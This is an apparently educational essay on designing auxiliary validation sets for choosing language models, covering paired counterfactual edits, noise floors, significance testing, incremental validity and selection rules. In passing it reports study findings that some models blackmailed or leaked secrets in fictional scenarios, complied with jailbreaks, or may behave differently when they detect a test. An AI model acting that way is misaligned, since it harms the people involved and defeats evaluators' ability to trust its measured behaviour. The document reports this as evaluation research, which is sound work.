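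| Statements about two photographs (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| What a phrase attaches to (English parsing) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

In the parsing task, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" became "They demanded talks with great urgency". The "with" phrase attaches to "talks" in the first sentence and to "demanded" in the second. Since there are two plausible attachments, 17.3% consistency means that the parser nearly always kept the same one regardless of the phrase's meaning. The last column is not comparable between tasks, because a set with two edits is harder to get entirely right than a set with one.

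The edited items might have been harder than the originals. To check, researchers who had not written the items answered at least 100 originals, each with one edited version, from four of the ten datasets. On three of the datasets, their scores fell by 3 points or less on the edited versions. On the fourth, Quoref, which asks who or what a passage is referring to, their scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so some of the model's drop probably reflects harder or less clear items.

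Gardner and colleagues advise writers not to look at a model's answers while they edit, because the items would then target that model's quirks. They also found the workload manageable. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 400 edits would take roughly 7 to 20 hours, although the parsing items took 15 minutes each.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) drew on software testing for a similar design in *Beyond Accuracy*. Their method, CheckList, uses up to three types of test for each ability. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple examples with known answers. An invariance test checks that the prediction stays the same after a change to the input that should not matter. A directional test checks that a meaningful change moves the prediction in a stated direction or to a stated answer.

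Whether an edit matters depends on the task and where the edit falls. One task was to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. Swapping a person's name in both questions should not change the answer, but a BERT model failed this test 11.8% of the time. Swapping it in only one should make the questions different, and the same model failed that test 35.1% of the time.

Invariance and directional tests compare a model's two outputs with each other, so they can run on unlabelled data. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer to both versions of an item passes an invariance test. One directional test added a rude sentence such as "You are lame" to a tweet and counted a failure only if the predicted sentiment became more positive, so a model that ignored the new sentence would pass. A validation set for choosing between models therefore needs a correct answer for both versions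 of each item.

A small trial suggests that the structure helps people find problems. Eighteen people with experience in language processing each spent two hours testing the BERT model on question pairs. Those who had CheckList's list of abilities and its tools for generating examples found an average of 6.2 serious faults, and those with neither found 2.2. The participants themselves rated how serious each fault was, though a new rater gave almost the same totals.

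More recent work measures both halves together in other settings. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that score how well a caption fits a picture. It measures how much the score changes when the caption is reworded and how often the score drops when the caption is made false. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tests language models that judge whether requests are safe, adding either an explanation of the request or unrelated text. The explanation helped on one of two datasets, and the unrelated text left most judges' average scores nearly unchanged. But an average can stay the same while individual answers change, as Zhang and colleagues showed with made-up words. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) reports the same pattern for edited logic questions.

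### Check the items

People who did not write the items should label them, seeing one version at a time and not the intended answer, because edits fail more often than their writers expect. In CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, crowd workers rewrote reviews to change the opinion of, say, the food, and five other workers labelled the results. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) collected 89 of these edits where most labellers saw no change in the opinion the edit was meant to alter.

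The paper mixed these edits with 440 that had worked to test whether language models could do the checking. Two model judges together rejected 84% of the failed edits, but also half of the good ones. Of the pairs they accepted, 94% were correct, compared with 83% before filtering. Model judges can therefore help filter a large set of easily produced drafts, but a builder who starts with 400 carefully written pairs would lose too many.

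Language models are also bad at writing relevant edits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of clinical questions that shares its short title with the CheckList paper, asked models to edit a case so that the right answer would change. Of 672 invalid attempts, 57.3% did not change the right answer, 26.0% changed more than necessary, and 15.5% restated the desired answer without changing the clinical facts.

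A model's perfect score is weak evidence that the labels are right. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests whether models can tell a misogynistic insult from a quotation or criticism of one, in text that mixes Hindi and English. A language model agreed with the intended labels on all 416 items, and the paper counts this as independent validation. It also describes the score as an optimistic ceiling for an "author-model", and a model that had any part in writing the items could repeat the mistakes in them. Hou and colleagues instead had experts review every question. The reviewers initially agreed 85.3% of the time on whether an item was valid, and the team dropped items still in dispute after discussion.

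#### Remove the context

If a model can answer an item without its context, the item does not test whether the model uses that context. Running the set again with the context removed identifies these items.

*CL-bench Life* (2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, is a good example. Its 405 tasks ask about everyday records such as group chats, scattered notes and workout logs. GPT-5.4 solved 19.3% of the tasks with the records and 1.7% without, so general knowledge is almost never enough. However, strict marking also helps keep the score without the records near zero. An answer must meet all of a task's criteria, 13.2 on average, so one written without the records could meet several and still fail.

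For items with two possible answers, the score without context should be close to 50%. This check would reveal a weakness in the shoe item, because a model that isn't shown the policy can assume the common 30-day limit and still get all three versions right. Varying the policy fixes this. Shoes that arrived 18 days ago are too late to return under a 14-day limit, while shoes that arrived in early February can still be returned under a 60-day limit. A model that assumes 30 days gets both wrong.

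The removal check shows that the context is necessary, but a model given the context can still misuse it. In the error analysis for CL-bench Life, 79.7% of GPT-5.4's failed answers misused some of the context and 36.0% left out relevant parts of it (an answer could do both).

#### Vary the formatting

Prompts often include a few worked examples with a separator between them. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 characters as the separator. The gap in MMLU score between the best and worst characters was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers could put any of these models first by changing the character.

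The gap between the best and worst of 30 settings overstates the usual effect. GPT-4o ranged from 33.0% to 78.6%, but its average was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the lowest score was far outside its normal range. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may vary less. A builder can still check for the effect with little effort by running the whole set in three or four layouts, using the same ones for every model, and treating a ranking as settled only if it holds in all of them. Stating the separator in the prompt also helps. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's score by 14.2 points.

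#### Check the marking

A refund decision is easy to mark automatically, but free-form answers usually need a person or another model to mark them. CL-bench Life used GPT-5.1 for marking, and a hand check of 100 of its results found more than 90% correct. The paper also compared three marking models, which agreed with each other on 93% to 94.5% of answers. Because most answers fail, two markers assigning passes and fails at random, at the same rates, would agree about 76% of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.71 and 0.77, which is good but leaves room for errors that matter when two models have similar scores.

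### Score by pair

A model passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. Counting single answers would hide the behaviour the set is meant to measure. Suppose a set has equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant pairs, and every item has two possible answers. A model that always gives both versions the same answer gets exactly one answer right in each relevant pair. If it also gets every irrelevant pair right, it scores 75% on single answers but passes only 50% of pairs.

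| Model | Single answers right | Relevant pairs passed | Irrelevant pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on every original, never changes its answer | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Right on every original, changes its answer after any edit | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Right three times in four, at random | 75% | 56% | 56% |
| Guesses | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Three of these models have the same accuracy. The one that never changes its answer passes every irrelevant pair, so a builder who tested only with irrelevant changes would pick it as the most reliable. The two pair scores should stay separate, because averaging them gives 50% to both the model that ignores edits and the one that reacts to all of them. If a single number is needed, the lower of the two scores is better, since both of those models then score zero.

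The drop in accuracy from original to edited items can't replace the pass rate on pairs. In Hou and colleagues' results, HealthGPT-Pro-4B had the smallest drop between ordinary and paired questions because it had little accuracy to lose, and it passed only 11.2% of pairs. The marker should also look at the final decision rather than the model's explanation, since models often mentioned the changed patient detail in their reasoning and then gave the old answer anyway.

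### Subtract the noise floor

Because language models answer with some randomness, some decisions would change even without an edit. The simplest way to measure this noise floor is to run every original a second time.

Suppose a model's decision changes in 30 of 200 irrelevant pairs, or 15%. When the shop runs the 200 originals again, the decision changes in 22 cases, or 11%. The edits can account for only the remaining 4 points. If the two counts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, so the edits may have had no effect.

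Running each version several times gives a more precise result than a single run, which records only a pass or a fail. If a model is right in four of five runs of the original and three of five runs of the edited version, its estimated chance of passing the pair is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.

Even with more runs, the noise floor still has to be subtracted. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of ten runs of the identical prompt will differ by about 18 percentage points on average. To estimate the floor for Instability, Zhang and colleagues take the answers without added text and randomly draw one group to serve as the baseline and others to serve as the edited runs. They calculate Instability from these groups, repeat this many times, and subtract the average from the measured value. They warn that this removes the typical amount of noise but does not give an unbiased estimate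 of the effect.

A second run without edits measures only sampling randomness. To show that a model responds to the date on the shoes in particular, and not to any edit, the shop also has to compare the relevant pairs with irrelevant pairs of matched size, as Yang and colleagues did with their rewordings.

### Use enough pairs to separate the models

Suppose the shop tests models A and B on the same 400 pairs, each written from a different original. A passes 320 and B passes 344.

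| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 290 | 30 |
| A fails | 54 | 26 |

B leads by 24 pairs, or 6 percentage points. The 316 pairs on which the models got the same result say nothing about which is better, so the uncertainty comes mostly from the 84 where they differed. The standard error of the difference is

√(30 + 54 − (54 − 30)²/400) / 400 = 0.023

or about 2.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 10.5 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for this kind of table, gives

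z = (54 − 30) / √(54 + 30) = 2.6

If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in a hundred. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of pairs would have given a standard error of 2.6 points, so comparing the models pair by pair gives a somewhat more precise estimate from the same data.

With 100 pairs and the same rates, B would still lead by 6 points, but the standard error would be 4.5 points and z would be 1.3. The interval would run from about −3 to 15 points, so A could be better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point difference, the shop needs about 450 pairs. For a 3-point difference, it needs about 1,800.

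MedPIC-Bench shows how imprecise a small set can be. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 43 of the 89 pairs and GPT-5 passed 34, a lead of 10 percentage points. By McNemar's test, this lead is significant at the 5% level only if the two models had different results on 21 pairs or fewer.

Repeated runs cannot make up for a shortage of items. GPT-5.4's score on CL-bench Life had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points over three runs. But a different selection of 405 similar tasks would move a score of 19.3% by about 2 points, and rerunning the same tasks doesn't measure that variation.

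The calculation for A and B also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the shop had written 40 templates and filled each with ten sets of names and dates, a model that misread one template would tend to fail all ten of its pairs. With a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same template, the standard error would rise from 2.3 to 3.8 points, and B's lead would no longer be significant. To account for this, Hou and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole clusters of related questions instead of single questions. Su and colleagues also cite a warning from Bowyer and colleagues (2025) that the usual formulas can give misleading error bars with only a few hundred items.

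### Common faults

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| A "relevant" edit leaves the right answer unchanged | Labellers who see only the edited version give the original answer |
| An edit changes several things at once | Labellers who see both versions list more than one difference |
| An "irrelevant" edit hints at another answer | Labellers disagree, or most models switch to the same new answer |
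| General knowledge is enough to answer | The score stays well above chance without the context |
| One answer is right too often | A program that always gives that answer scores above 50% on single items |
| The layout decides the ranking | The order of the models changes with the separator |
| The writer aimed at one model's mistakes | That model does much worse than others with similar main scores |
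| Many items are near-copies | Results within a template nearly always agree |

The builder should first read the items that every model fails, because a wrong label and a hard question look the same in the scores. Faulty items should be repaired or removed before the builder finds out which model they favour. Otherwise, each decision to drop a doubtful item can bias the comparison, even unintentionally.

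## Justifying the auxiliary set and choosing a model with it

Using an auxiliary validation set can mean turning down the model at the top of the leaderboard. Whoever does that needs an argument, and a complete one has four premises:

1. The main score leaves the ability open among the leading models, so a high scorer might have a lot of it or very little.
2. The candidates really do differ in the ability.
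3. The auxiliary set measures the ability and adds information to the main score.
4. Choosing a model by the set does not destroy what the set measures.

If any of these is false, the set gives no good reason to overrule the leaderboard.

### What a high score leaves open

Retrained copies of one model can share a main score and behave differently elsewhere, but buyers usually compare products from different developers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 such models, all released in 2024 or 2025. One of them, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Of the 18 models in the main comparison, six had published GPQA scores between 44% and 51%. Their AgentHarm safety scores ran from 0.24 to 0.78, almost as wide a range as across all 18 (0.24 to 0.89). AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful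 task as safe, so some of this spread may come from models failing at tasks rather than refusing them.

GPQA is a single quiz, and a defender of leaderboards could answer that a broad index does better. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) provides figures for that defence. It uses a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with 96 model configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks studied. Four of the twelve are meant to resemble paid professional work. For these four, a plain average of the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance.

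That figure covers configurations from weak to strong, whereas a buyer chooses among a few leaders with similar averages. Suppose the leaders' averages are spread 30% as widely as those of all 96 configurations, and the scatter around the prediction stays the same. The average then accounts for 0.77 × 0.3², or 0.069, of the original variance and leaves 0.23 unexplained. Among the leaders, it therefore explains 0.069/(0.069 + 0.23), or 23%, of the variance. Part of the unexplained variance is noise, so finding out how much the leaders really differ requires measuring them.

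### Whether the candidates differ

Some differences between products are very large. Wang and colleagues tested models in fictional scenarios that gave them a motive to blackmail someone or leak secrets. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. In a larger group of 41 models, they adjusted the safety ranks for MMLU and GPQA scores. The developer accounted for 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% in resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Some of this developer effect is due to chance, because several developers contributed only three or four models.

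A set can also miss differences between models because it is too easy. With one well-known jailbreak prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every forbidden request, so the test could not separate those 11. Averaging over three jailbreak prompts left no model with a perfect score. If the candidates still score alike on harder items, and the set has enough items to reveal a difference that would matter, the builder should accept the result and choose by the main score.

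The opposite mistake is to treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability when the marking rule produced it. R-Judge, another of the benchmarks, asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

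F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

On R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, even though all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. Builders can catch this fault by entering a few such programs as extra candidates. If one beats a real model, the marking rule needs to change before anyone compares products.

### Whether the set only measures general ability

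The strongest evidence against special-purpose tests comes from AI safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on capability benchmarks such as MMLU and found the weighted combination of those scores that varied most across the models. This "capabilities score" captured about 71% of the variance. They then calculated its rank correlation with the models' scores on each safety benchmark, where a higher safety score always meant a safer model.

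| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Using the facts given and not a stereotype | 0.77 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on a stereotype when facts are missing | −0.37 |
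| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. They call it safetywashing when someone presents a capability gain as a safety gain.

The two rows for BBQ, a test of social bias, matter most for context-sensitive behaviour. An ambiguous question describes two people without identifying which one did something, so the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. The disambiguated version adds the missing fact, so the right answer is a name. More capable models tended to do better when the fact was there and slightly worse when it was missing, so a designer who tested only the disambiguated version would have built another capability benchmark.

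Newer work finds the same fault in current practice. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. The team's test of a suspect benchmark is simple enough for any builder to copy:

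relabelling score = average correlation with tests of the suspected ability − average correlation with other tests of the claimed ability

Both averages use the absolute values of the correlations. A positive result suggests that the benchmark is misnamed. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same format sometimes correlate more strongly than benchmarks described as testing the same thing, so the comparison should include tests in several formats.

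As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a test is good. Random scores would also have a correlation near zero. A test with a correlation of 0.8 can still be useful, since 36% of its variance is not shared with capability. In both cases, the builder has to find out whether the unshared part is useful.

### Incremental validity

Incremental validity is what a second measure reveals about the ability of interest beyond what the first already revealed. Psychologists usually test it by regression in two steps, a procedure that *Incremental Validity of ADHD Dimensions in the Predictions of Emotional Symptoms* sets out. Applied to models, the steps are:

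success in use = a + b × main score

success in use = a + b × main score + c × auxiliary score

The analyst notes how much of the variance in success each equation explains (R²) and tests whether the increase is larger than chance would produce. This increase is the auxiliary set's incremental validity.

Employment tests provide a worked example. *Criterion Validity of Cognitive Reflection for Predicting Job Performance and Training Proficiency* asks whether a test of cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer, adds anything to an intelligence test. Intelligence correlates with job performance at 0.44, cognitive reflection does so at 0.36, and the two correlate with each other at 0.53. Alone, intelligence explains 0.44², or 19.4%, of the variance in performance. Together the two tests explain

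(0.44² + 0.36² − 2 × 0.44 × 0.36 × 0.53)/(1 − 0.53²) = 21.6%

Cognitive reflection alone would explain 13%, but it adds only 2.2 points because most of what it measures overlaps with intelligence. For success in training, where the correlations are 0.62 and 0.37, the same calculation gives an increase of 0.2 points. Whether a second test is worth running therefore depends on what the user wants to predict. An auxiliary set that helps a shop choose a model for refund decisions may add nothing for a law firm.

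#### Noise in the main score

The regression can make the auxiliary set appear to add information that it doesn't. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings, both of which rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the link. Controlling instead for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt leaves some of the effect of temperature in place, so ice cream sales still seem to predict drownings. In 10,000 simulations, that false result was statistically significant 92% of the time.

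A leaderboard score is likewise a rough measure of general capability. Imagine an auxiliary set that measures nothing except general capability. Let it and the main score each have a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in the scores reflects real differences, with independent errors. Let general capability correlate with success in use at 0.8. The two scores then correlate with each other at 0.80, and each correlates with success at 0.716. After controlling for the main score, the correlation between the auxiliary score and success is

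(0.716 − 0.80 × 0.716)/√((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.716²)) = 0.34

With 30 models, an analyst testing at the 5% level would find this "significant" more than 40% of the time. Collecting more models makes the error more likely, because a larger sample makes the leftover capability easier to detect.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate abilities and measurement errors separately. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) develops a related approach for language models, in which a model's scale influences its capabilities, and those capabilities produce the observed scores with some error. A builder without enough data for either approach can at least do the calculation above with plausible reliabilities, and treat an auxiliary correlation as real only if it is clearly larger than the value the calculation gives.

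#### Too few models

Even a useful set may show no detectable increase, because a leaderboard has few models compared with the thousands of people in a psychological study. Wang and colleagues tested whether three of their safety benchmarks predicted an agent's success at customer-service tasks after adjusting for MMLU and GPQA. They detected no such relationship for any of the three, but with 19 models, a correlation had to be about 0.62 or more for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

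Small samples also produce correlations that disappear when more models are added. Across seven models, those that behaved more safely on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognising harmless actions on R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64), which looked like a trade-off between caution and discernment. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

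Zhu describes two tests that need only leaderboard scores, not data on use. The first checks whether the new benchmark forms its own factor, a hidden quantity inferred from scores that rise and fall together. The second checks whether several factors drawn from the remaining benchmarks predict the new one better than the plain average of those benchmarks does. The tests gave opposite results for the four professional-work benchmarks, which formed no separate factor, although using three factors raised the predicted share of their variance from 77% to 81%. This gain appeared with linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

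These tests suit a benchmark that is related to others on the leaderboard. If an auxiliary set measures something quite new, no combination of the other benchmarks can predict it, so it would fail the prediction test because of the novelty that makes it valuable. Zhu accepts that such a benchmark needs an outside criterion.

### Does the designer merely prefer this ability?

An auxiliary set for context-sensitive behaviour has to be justified by showing that it predicts how models behave in use. Otherwise, a sceptic may say that the designer could as easily have chosen politeness or brevity, and that a model's failure on the set is a failure only by the designer's taste. Showing that results on the set differ from the main score does not answer this objection, because results on a test of brevity would differ too.

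The shop from the refund example could check this with past requests that played no part in writing the pairs:

1. Staff decide the right outcome of, say, 600 requests without seeing any model's answer.
2. They mark which requests turn on a single detail, such as a date or a condition in the policy.
3. Before running the models, the shop writes down which candidate it expects to make fewer mistakes, and on which requests.
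4. It runs the candidates and compares their mistakes on the marked requests and on the rest.

Suppose 150 of 600 requests are marked as depending on a detail. The candidate with the better auxiliary score gets 9 of these wrong, and its rival gets 27 wrong. On the other 450 requests, they make 20 and 18 mistakes respectively. The first candidate's advantage appears only on the marked requests, as expected from the auxiliary scores, and a general difference in quality would not explain this. If both candidates had made about 18 mistakes on the marked requests, the shop would have little reason to consider the auxiliary set.

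Comparing two finalists shows whether the set worked for this choice, but not how well it works in general. To measure that, the shop could also run older and cheaper models and fit the two equations. With twelve models, a correlation that controls for the main score must reach about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level, so the shop would detect only a strong relationship.

The outside criterion must differ substantively from the auxiliary set. The largest correlation Wang and colleagues found after adjusting for capability was 0.72, between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests and use OpenAI language models as graders. The researchers therefore treat the result as agreement between two tests of the same thing, not as evidence of general safety. The correlation supports using AgentHarm to predict compliance, but not to predict whether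 an agent will leak a secret.

Past requests can't show whether the auxiliary set is justified when it tests for rare disasters. A model that makes no catastrophic mistake in 600 requests could still make up to about one in every 200, at the 95% confidence level. When even one mistake would be intolerable, the case for the set depends on how closely its items resemble the feared situation, and the sceptic is right that this is a judgement.

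### Selecting is different from training

The remaining worry is that a test stops working once people act on its results. Whether that happens depends on how they use them: to choose between finished models, or to shape a model during training.

Suppose a developer has many ideas for training a model to use context properly, and one in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90% of good models pass and 90% of bad models fail. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 would produce good models, 90 of which pass, and 900 would produce bad models, 90 of which also pass. If the developer tries one idea after another until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being good. Since 18% of attempts pass, this takes 1/0.18, or about 5.6, attempts on average.

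Now suppose the developer adds the test to the training objective, and a small adjustment can make a bad model pass while leaving it bad. Training will tend to find that adjustment because it is easier than making the model good. Nearly every model then passes, but the share of good ones stays at about 10%. Using the test only to reject models works better because the models were not trained to pass it.

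The general rule, in odds, is

odds of good after passing = (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models) × odds of good before

In the example, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so odds of 1 to 9 before the test become even after a model passes. Rejecting models that fail achieves little when the ideas and the test are poorer. If one model in a hundred is good and good models are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being good.

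This argument assumes that the attempts are independent, but ideas from one team tend to share flaws. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the team's ideas work and that none do. The average is still 10%, but the first model to pass has only a 35% chance of being good, because the chance is 69% if some ideas work and zero if none do. A long run of failures is then evidence against all the team's ideas, and the developer should take it seriously instead of continuing until a model passes by luck.

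A serious objection to the claim that training on a test always wastes it is that training changes both parts of the formula. It may make the test useless for telling good models from bad, but also make good models much more common. If training on examples of context use raised the share of good models from 10% to 60%, the developer would have a 60% chance of a good model even with a worthless test, compared with 50% from rejection, and would need only one attempt. Training is more likely to be the better choice when the examples teach most of the ability, or when they come early in training, before the model is capable enough to game them. Both sides rely on assumed numbers, including the 10% and 60% here, rather than experimental results.

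A developer can get part of each benefit by training on some kinds of context change and reserving others for selection. A buyer can only accept or reject finished models. For the buyer, the premise fails mainly if the model's maker has trained on the same items or close copies of them, which is a reason to keep the set private. Repeatedly using a set to select models also makes it less informative, though more slowly than training on it does.

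### Selection rules in DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* shows how much the choice of validation data can matter. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a training method for unfamiliar data as incomplete unless it specifies how to select a model. Many earlier papers did not specify this, so readers could not tell whether the researchers had picked their settings by looking at the test data.

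Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain for testing, trained each method on the others with 20 random settings, and used each of three rules to pick one setting. The table gives the accuracy on the hidden domain. IRM is a method that looks for features whose relationship to the label is the same in every training domain.

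| Selection rule | Assumption | Ordinary training, seven collections (%) | IRM, ColoredMNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on held-out images from the training domains | The new domain resembles the old ones | 67.0 | 51.8 |
| Best on average when each training domain in turn is left out of training | Old and new domains are drawn from a common pool | 63.8 | 36.3 |
| Best on held-out images from the hidden domain | The chooser has labelled images of the new domain | 68.9 | 70.2 |

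On the coloured digits of ColoredMNIST, IRM's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 70.2% when only the rule for choosing a model changed. Good settings were already among the 20 tried, but validation on images from the training domains could not identify them because the colour shortcut still worked there. Across all seven collections, ordinary training gained only 1.9 points.

Choosing a model by leaving out one domain at a time worked less well than using the ordinary validation set, even though it seems closer to testing on new data. On ColoredMNIST, it did worse than guessing between the two labels. An auxiliary set that differs from the training data in the wrong way can therefore lead to a worse choice of model than having no auxiliary set. These results come from small networks from 2020, but the need to match the set's differences to the expected use does not depend on network size.

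Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the third rule an oracle and do not accept it for comparing methods, because it uses information about the test domain. When they used it, they evaluated each of 20 settings once on the test domain and did not allow early stopping. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much accuracy selecting on the test domain adds. On one group of domains from NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by background, selecting separately for each test domain added 1.26 points, while selecting a single setting for three domains together added 0.72. Across four groups of domains, sharing one setting reduced the gain by 35% to 79%.

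Choosing a model by its test results counts as leakage in research, but it is the purpose of a buyer's auxiliary set, because the buyer wants a model that suits a known use. The buyer still benefits from Yu and colleagues' remedy of testing on several sets. A model that does well on refund requests from three product lines, for example, is less likely to have been chosen because of the quirks of one of them.

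### Selecting by the worst group

All three of DomainBed's rules maximise an average, so they can pick a model that fails on a small part of the data. Selecting by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, prevents this. Scoring an auxiliary set by the lower of its pass rates on relevant and irrelevant pairs applies the same rule to two groups.

Suppose a validation set has 1,000 photographs: 450 cows on grass, 50 cows on sand, 450 camels on sand and 50 camels on grass. One classifier relies on the background and gets 98% of the usual combinations right but only 40% of the unusual ones. Another gets 91% of every group right. The first has higher overall accuracy, 92.2% to 91%, but the second has higher worst-group accuracy, 91% to 40%.

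The rule requires group labels (here, each photograph's background) only for the validation set. Labelling 1,000 photographs takes far less work than labelling a million training images.

Without group labels, the chooser can use worst-class accuracy, the lower of the accuracies on cows and on camels. This fails in the example because each class contains the same share of unusual photographs and the background classifier scores 92.2% on both. If the set instead had 400 cows on grass, 100 cows on sand and 500 camels on sand, the background classifier would still lead on overall accuracy with 92.2%, but it would get only 86.4% of the cows right, and a chooser using worst-class accuracy would pick the better classifier. Worst-class accuracy is therefore a workable substitute when the neglected group is mostly in one class, which the chooser can't check without group labels for at least a sample.

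A model's lowest group score is unreliable when the groups are small. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 examples, its lowest measured score will be around 82% by chance. Anyone who plans to choose a model by its lowest group score should therefore collect more examples from rare groups than their natural share.

### Combining the two scores

Each candidate now has a main score and an auxiliary score, and the two scores may rank the candidates differently. Suppose model P has a main score of 88 and model Q has 85. On the auxiliary set, where a model's score is the lower of its two pass rates, P has 78 and Q has 91.

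| Rule | Setting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum threshold | At least 90 on the auxiliary set, then the highest main score | Q |
| Weighted sum | 10% weight on the auxiliary score | P, by 87.0 to 85.6 |
| Weighted sum | 30% weight on the auxiliary score | Q, by 86.8 to 85.0 |
| Tie-break | Main scores within 2 points count as tied | P |
| Tie-break | Main scores within 4 points count as tied | Q |

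A weighted sum lets a high score on one set make up for a low score on the other. With a 30% auxiliary weight, a model with a main score of 97 and an auxiliary score of 68 would get 88.3 and beat both P and Q, although it fails almost a third of the pairs of one kind. This trade-off is reasonable only if whoever is choosing can put a price on each kind of mistake. If a point of main score saves the shop £200 a month and an auxiliary point saves £80, P's lead on the main score is worth £600 a month and Q's lead on the auxiliary score is worth £1,040. Without such prices the weight is arbitrary, and here the choice switches from P to Q when the weight passes 19%.

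The tie-break uses the auxiliary set only when the main score can't separate the models, so its margin should reflect the uncertainty in the main score. Comparing models in pairs may not produce an overall winner. For example, with a margin of 2 points, models A, B and C could have main scores of 88, 86.5 and 85 and auxiliary scores of 70, 80 and 90. B beats A and C beats B on the tie-break, but A beats C on the main score. The chooser can avoid this by considering only models within 2 points of the highest main score and picking the one with the best auxiliary score, which here is B.

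For the refund shop, a threshold fits best, because the shop had already decided that a model must pass 90% of both kinds of pair. A threshold also gives no credit for extra points once a model has passed. Its weakness is that sampling error can decide whether a model near the cutoff passes. With 400 pairs of each kind, a pass rate near 90% has a standard error of 1.5 points, so a model that exactly meets the requirement will fail about half the time on either kind. If the shop wants no more than a 5% risk of accepting a model whose true rate on one kind is below 90%, it must require an observed rate of about 92.5%, and Q would not qualify. The other two rules would still select a model, but the threshold leaves the shop with no acceptable one. If its requirement was right, the shop should keep deciding refunds by hand.

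## Recognising when an auxiliary set has stopped working

A rising score on an auxiliary set may mean that models have improved, but it can also come from overuse of the set, training aimed at it, leaked items, or models that behave differently when they detect a test. Each cause leaves different signs and needs a different remedy.

### Repeated use

Whoever picks the highest of many scores also picks the luckiest. Take 20 models that would each pass 80% of an unlimited supply of pairs. On a set of 400 pairs, each score has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be 3.7 points too high on average. In general,

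expected excess = c × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true pass rate, n is the number of pairs, and c is the average highest value among that many draws from a standard normal curve.

| Equally good candidates | Excess with 400 pairs (points) | Excess with 1,600 pairs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The excess is smaller when models make similar mistakes, because they tend to be lucky on the same items. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess is half as large.

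The problem gets worse when developers use earlier scores to design later submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a competition with hidden yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. The vote combines their small advantages over chance. With 400 submissions and 4,000 hidden answers, the luckiest single submission would match about 52% of the answers. The vote would match about 57%, but it would do no better than chance on any other questions.

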